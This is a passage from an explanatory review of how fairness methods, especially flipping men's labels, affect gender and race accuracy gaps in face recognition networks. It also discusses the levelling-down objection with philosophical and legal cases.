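| ResNet-100 | 99.0% → 92.6% | 0.48 → 2.12 | 4.3 → 2.1 |

Neto and colleagues conclude that smaller and quantised networks are more biased. The standard deviations support this, but the error ratio fell in three of the four networks because errors rose for every group. With 8 bits, the standard deviation rose by no more than 0.27 points. Adjusting the 6-bit networks with generated faces instead of real ones reduced the standard deviation in all four. Neto and colleagues note that nobody knows whether these findings hold for gender.

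The available results on gender come from tasks other than face recognition. In *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022), pruning widened the gap between men's and women's accuracy from 2.4 to 15.6 points on one dataset, and making groups of weights share the same value widened it to 19.8. Quantisation had no visible effect on that dataset, and none of the methods seemed to widen the gap on another.

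Engineers can also take fairness into account when they choose which connections to delete from a network. *FairGRAPE* (2022) describes a pruning method that estimates how much each connection matters to each demographic group and preserves the balance between groups. It is designed for classifying features such as gender and race, although Dooley and colleagues describe it as a method for face recognition. Caldeira and colleagues point out that the method copies the original network's balance, so if that network is already less accurate for women, the pruned one is likely to be too.

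## Flipping men's labels, and what a smaller gap costs

Label flipping narrows the gender gap by giving a random share of men's training photographs the names of other men, so the network learns partly from wrong labels. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this on CelebA in 2021, citing earlier work by Chang and colleagues. At the highest flipping rate, it closed most of ResNet-18's gender gap on test data, but almost entirely by making the network worse at recognising men.

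### Accuracy with flipped labels

The method swaps labels only among men, so women's labels remain correct. People in the training data have about 20 photographs each. At a flipping rate of 30%, about six of a typical man's photographs carry other men's names, and about six photographs of other men carry his. The six wrongly given his name nearly always show six different men, so they pull his centre in different directions, while his 14 correctly labelled photographs pull it in one direction. Even at 50%, his ten correctly labelled photographs are the only consistent group under his name, which is probably why the network still learns to recognise men.

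The table gives men's accuracy first in each pair, with gaps in percentage points.

| Network | Labels flipped | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 97.7% / 94.7% | 84.4% / 77.1% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 94.6% / 94.2% | 82.5% / 77.1% | 93.6% / 89.0% | 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
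| ResNet-18 | 30% | 73.6% / 89.8% | 78.2% / 76.1% | 92.4% / 89.4% | −16.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 25.3% / 88.9% | 68.6% / 74.9% | 90.0% / 88.7% | −63.6 | −6.3 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | None | 99.3% / 98.2% | 89.0% / 82.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 1.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 84.8% / 96.4% | 85.3% / 83.4% | 94.9% / 91.8% | −11.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 50% | 35.0% / 95.4% | 79.1% / 82.8% | 93.2% / 91.4% | −60.4 | −3.7 | 1.8 |

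With 30% of men's labels flipped, ResNet-18's test accuracy fell by 0.8 points for men and rose by 0.8 for women, so average accuracy hardly changed. ResNet-152's accuracy rose by 1.1 points for women, with no loss for men. At 50%, ResNet-18's accuracy for men dropped to 90.0%, increasing their errors by almost half, and its accuracy for women returned nearly to its original level.

At 50% flipping, the gap reversed on the training and validation images but still favoured men on the test images. This is probably because the wrong labels taught the network to confuse particular men with each other, which also lowers its accuracy on new photographs of them. It saw no wrong labels for the men in the test, so its accuracy on them probably fell only because the embeddings got worse overall. An engineer who increased the flipping until the validation gap reached zero would stop at roughly 35% and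 still have a test gap of well over 2 points.

The training gap of −63.6 points is harder to interpret because Cherepanova and colleagues do not say whether training accuracy counts the original names or the flipped ones as correct. If it counts the flipped ones, a network that recognised every man perfectly would score only about 50%.

A single test on these 1,000 people can reliably detect a change in the gap of roughly 2 points or more. The reductions at 50% (3.3 points for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-152) are large enough, but those at 30% aren't. Women's test accuracy rose in all five networks trained with flipped labels. This suggests a real effect, but the five comparisons use only two baselines, and a baseline that scored slightly low by chance would produce the same pattern.

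The method did not work elsewhere. On VGGFace2, Dooley and colleagues found that it raised the overall error of all four networks they compared. On chest X-rays, Cherepanova and colleagues flipped 1% of the diagnoses for women, and the average AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.725 for women and, oddly, from 0.816 to 0.700 for men. Some of this drop is probably noise, since the X-ray test was so small. A flipped diagnosis is also always the opposite of the truth, which may do more damage than giving faces various wrong names.

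### Why noise might help women

Cherepanova and colleagues call the gain for women surprising and do not explain it. The explanation below is conjecture, although some of their other results are relevant to it.

Wrong labels may stop the network from memorising its training data. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, give a reason why that could matter more for women. They split each group's expected error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (how badly the model fits even with typical training data) and variance $V$ (the extra error that comes from depending on one particular training sample). Leaving out some constants, the difference between women's and men's error is:

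$$|(N_w+B_w+V_w)-(N_m+B_m+V_m)|\approx|V_w-V_m|$$

A network large enough to fit its training images almost perfectly has close to zero bias. Noise, which here means disagreement between labels for the same image, is zero because datasets such as CelebA record only one label per image. Nearly all the remaining gap therefore comes from differences in how well the network generalises to new images of each group. $V_w$ could fall if a little label noise makes the network rely less on accidental details of its training images.

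When 30% of men's labels were flipped, ResNet-18's training accuracy for women fell from 94.7% to 89.8%, although women's labels were unchanged, while their test accuracy rose. Both changes are consistent with less memorising. Flipping 10% raised test accuracy by 0.4 points for both genders. The mild equal-loss penalty, which mislabels nobody but also lowers training accuracy, raised women's test accuracy by 0.5 points in ResNet-18 and 0.9 in ResNet-152. So any mild obstacle to memorising might help about as much as flipping men's labels. Flipping the same share of everybody's labels would test this, but Cherepanova and colleagues do not report doing so. Zietlow and colleagues list noise in training among the ways to make a model worse for every group, so the amount of noise presumably matters.

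Another possibility is that wrong labels, by pulling men's images towards other men's centres, crowd men together and leave more room for women. The angles between people would show whether this happens, but Cherepanova and colleagues give them only for the larger margin.

It seems less likely that women benefit simply because men have less influence on training. In the 2022 experiments that varied the share of men in the training data, cutting it from 50% to 30% did not raise ResNet-152's accuracy for women.

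### Who gains and who loses

The change in the gap equals the change in men's accuracy minus the change in women's. If the gap shrinks by 1 point, women may have gained one point, men may have lost one, or men may have lost three and women two. The table splits each change in the test gap into the changes for men and women, for all the methods in the 2021 experiment, leaving out networks that collapsed. Gender removal and the held-out penalty each have their own baseline. All figures are percentage points, and a dash means no reported result.

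| Method | ResNet-18, men | ResNet-18, women | ResNet-18, gap | ResNet-152, men | ResNet-152, women | ResNet-152, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-loss penalty, α = 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Equal-loss penalty, α = 1 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Held-out penalty, α = 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | – | – | – |
| Held-out penalty, α = 1 | −5.6 | −6.8 | +1.2 | – | – | – |
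| Min-max training | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| Larger margin for women | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −5.0 | +3.9 |
| Gender removal, men's embeddings, α = 3 | −4.2 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −6.4 | −3.6 | −2.8 |
| Gender removal, women's embeddings, α = 3 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +3.0 | −1.9 | −5.7 | +3.8 |
| 10% of men's labels flipped | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| 30% of men's labels flipped | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
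| 50% of men's labels flipped | −3.2 | +0.1 | −3.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 | −2.4 |

Flipping half of men's labels narrowed ResNet-18's gap by 3.3 points, as men's accuracy fell by 3.2 points and women's rose by 0.1. This is levelling down, in which a gap narrows because the better-served group does worse. In a harsher form, both groups do worse, and the gap narrows only because the better-served group loses more. Gender removal had this harsher effect when it altered men's embeddings, as did the equal-loss penalty at α = 1.

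Flipping 50% of men's labels instead of 30% is also the harsher kind of levelling down, because it lowered accuracy for both genders in both networks. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for men and 0.7 for women in ResNet-18, and by 1.7 and 0.4 in ResNet-152. Because the gap still narrowed, 50% would look better to someone who considered only the gap.

No method in the table raised women's accuracy by more than 1.1 points. In all four cases where the gap shrank by more than 1.6 points, drops in men's accuracy accounted for most or all of the change.

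Zietlow and colleagues found the same thing when recognising features such as eyeglasses in CelebA photographs. They tested a range of published fairness methods, and nearly all lowered accuracy for both women and men while improving the usual fairness scores. They blame the scores in part. Most papers report overall accuracy and a gap, and when accuracy falls and the gap narrows, readers assume that one group gained at the other's expense, though both may have lost accuracy.

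Their own method adds generated training images and did slightly better. In a test with 10,000 real training images, it raised accuracy for the gender with lower accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy rose by a similar amount. But the difference in true positive rates, the standard measure of unfairness, grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points. The gains are tiny, but a team that selected models by that measure would have rejected this model even though it was more accurate for both genders.

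They recommend judging a model by its error rate on the group it serves worst. By that measure, 30% flipping is the best method in the table for both networks, with women's accuracy at 89.4% and 91.8%. The mild penalty nearly matches this for ResNet-152, at 91.6%, and also improves results for men.

### Whether equality that helps nobody has value

A woman whom the network fails to recognise gains nothing if it also fails to recognise more men. This is the core of the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to the objection, there is nothing good about reducing inequality if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the objection to the field's usual definition of fairness, shrinking gaps while keeping as much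 accuracy as possible, and argues that this definition oversimplifies equality.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes requiring equality and also requiring that no group end up worse off than it would be without any fairness method. The paper prints "better off", but the argument only makes sense with "worse off". For ResNet-18, meeting both requirements would mean raising women's accuracy from 88.6% to at least 93.2%. None of the methods in the table comes close to that.

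Another approach is to set a minimum level of performance for every group instead of aiming for equality. A minimum is easier to meet, but it requires choosing what to measure and how high to set the level. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what should be above the minimum. In face recognition, it could be the share of genuine pairs accepted, protection from false matches, or both. If the minimum were 90% rank-1 accuracy, the ordinary ResNet-152 would pass with its gap of 4.2 points, while every version of ResNet-18 would fail.

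Defenders of equality often reply that equality can make a situation better in one respect without making it better overall. Someone can regret the unequal treatment of women and still refuse to flip half of men's labels. Some egalitarians care less about how outcomes are distributed than about how people treat each other. If a government installs passport gates that it knows work worse for women, the wrong may lie in the government's indifference, and that wrong remains even if fixing the gates would leave men worse off. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that we need an account of how inequality can be bad before we can decide how far principles of equality extend.

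*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) gives a version of the equal-treatment view in which a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for a systematically disadvantaged group without a "disproportionate decline" for an advantaged one. On the measured figures, the ordinary ResNet-152 fails this test, because 30% flipping improved results for women without worsening them for men. The principle does not support 50% flipping, which made results worse for women than 30% did. It therefore treats unequal performance as an injustice without recommending levelling down.

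Another reply to the objection is that lower accuracy in face recognition doesn't always make people worse off. A man whom a government is trying to identify in a crowd of protesters is better off if the system misses him. People who think a particular use of face recognition is harmful may prefer a less accurate system, or hope that poor performance delays or blocks its deployment, a possibility that *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* also considers.

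This reply has two weaknesses. In a search without a threshold, like the CelebA test, every miss puts a stranger at the top of the list, so with a less accurate system more of the wrong people come under suspicion. And if the worry is surveillance, flipping men's labels protects only some men, and only by accident, whereas restricting the use of face recognition would protect both women and men.

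American courts have faced the same choice when a law treats two groups unequally. *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down* (Huq, 2022) starts from *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*, a 2017 Supreme Court case about children born abroad to one American parent. An American father had to have lived in the United States for much longer than an American mother before he could pass on his citizenship. The Court held that this was unconstitutional sex discrimination, then applied the longer requirement to mothers too. The man who brought the case gained nothing, and some children of American mothers would no longer qualify for citizenship.

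Scholars disagree about such rulings. Thomas (2019), in *Leveling Down Gender Equality*, wants a strong presumption in favour of levelling up in sex discrimination cases, and quotes the Court's earlier statement that "extension, rather than nullification" is ordinarily the proper remedy. Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, would ask what levelling down expresses and whether it is compatible with equal concern for everyone. Huq is more sympathetic to levelling down, and argues that some theories of constitutional equality, including ones committed to racial and gender justice, can favour it in suitable cases.

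*Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) shows why motive matters to many people who object to equalising by making some worse off. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed or privatised them, leaving Black and white residents equally without public pools. Huq finds the city's decision objectionable mainly because a racist fear of mixing motivated it. An engineer who flips men's labels is trying to help women, so the complaint about contempt hardly applies, though the complaint about waste still does.

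None of these rulings concerns software, but rules for software can have the same problem. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audiences for certain ads more balanced. The system improved the settlement's measures of balance, but it also raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures did not rule this out. A regulator who limited the gender gap in face recognition without setting a minimum accuracy would risk the same result.

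### Costs to other groups

Narrowing the gap between women and men can also widen other gaps that no one is monitoring. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, a term from Kearns and colleagues (2018). They attribute it to the network placing similar images close together, so that a change in its decisions tends to affect whole clusters of people with the same skin tone or age.

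In their clearest example, which used chest X-rays, an equal-loss penalty cut the gap between men's and women's AUC for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but it widened the gaps between age groups. Most of the narrowing between men and women came from a 0.061 drop in men's AUC, while women's rose by only 0.011.

For faces, the network trained with a larger margin for women was tested first, on new photographs of people in the training data. Dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the images that the network newly got wrong and 3.8% of those it newly got right, a statistically significant difference. They therefore got less than their share of the benefit, but did not necessarily lose overall. More images became right than wrong in this validation set, and if the ratio was above about 1.7 to 1, more images of dark-skinned people also became right than wrong.

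They then tested the networks on BUPT-Balancedface, which has race labels. The changes in brackets are in points.

| Group | Baseline | Larger margin for women | Men's labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.3% | 88.8% (−4.5) | 93.8% (+0.5) |
| Asian | 90.2% | 85.6% (−4.6) | 91.7% (+1.5) |
| White | 94.1% | 90.1% (−4.0) | 95.0% (+0.9) |
| Indian | 94.7% | 92.1% (−2.6) | 94.4% (−0.3) |

The larger margin lowered accuracy for every group, which is a more serious problem than its effect on inequality. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian people, who already had the lowest, and by 2.6 points for Indian people, who had the highest, so the gap between them grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points. As with gender, whether this counts as more inequality depends on the measure, because errors rose by almost half for both groups and the Asian error rate stayed at about 1.8 times the Indian one.

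Flipping men's labels raised accuracy for three of the four groups, most of all for Asian people, and reduced the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracies to 3.3 points. Cherepanova and colleagues write that all four groups improved, but in their figures accuracy for Indian people fell from 94.7% to 94.4%. They do not say how many labels they flipped or which network they used, and they do not report women and men separately within each group. BUPT-Balancedface, like CelebA, consists of celebrities, some of whom may also be in the CelebA training data. Still, a gain for most groups on another dataset fits the conjecture that a little noise improves the embeddings in general.

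A method designed for race could likewise widen the gender gap, and testing smaller groups reveals such trade-offs. *CIFA* (2026) tests smaller groups in face analysis, not identity matching, and compares the worst-served group's accuracy before and after each fix. With a vision transformer on the UTKFace dataset, a method similar to min-max training raised that group's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.6%, while overall accuracy fell only from about 93.7% to 93.5%. A different method worked best on each of the other two datasets, so engineers would have to compare several methods on their own data.
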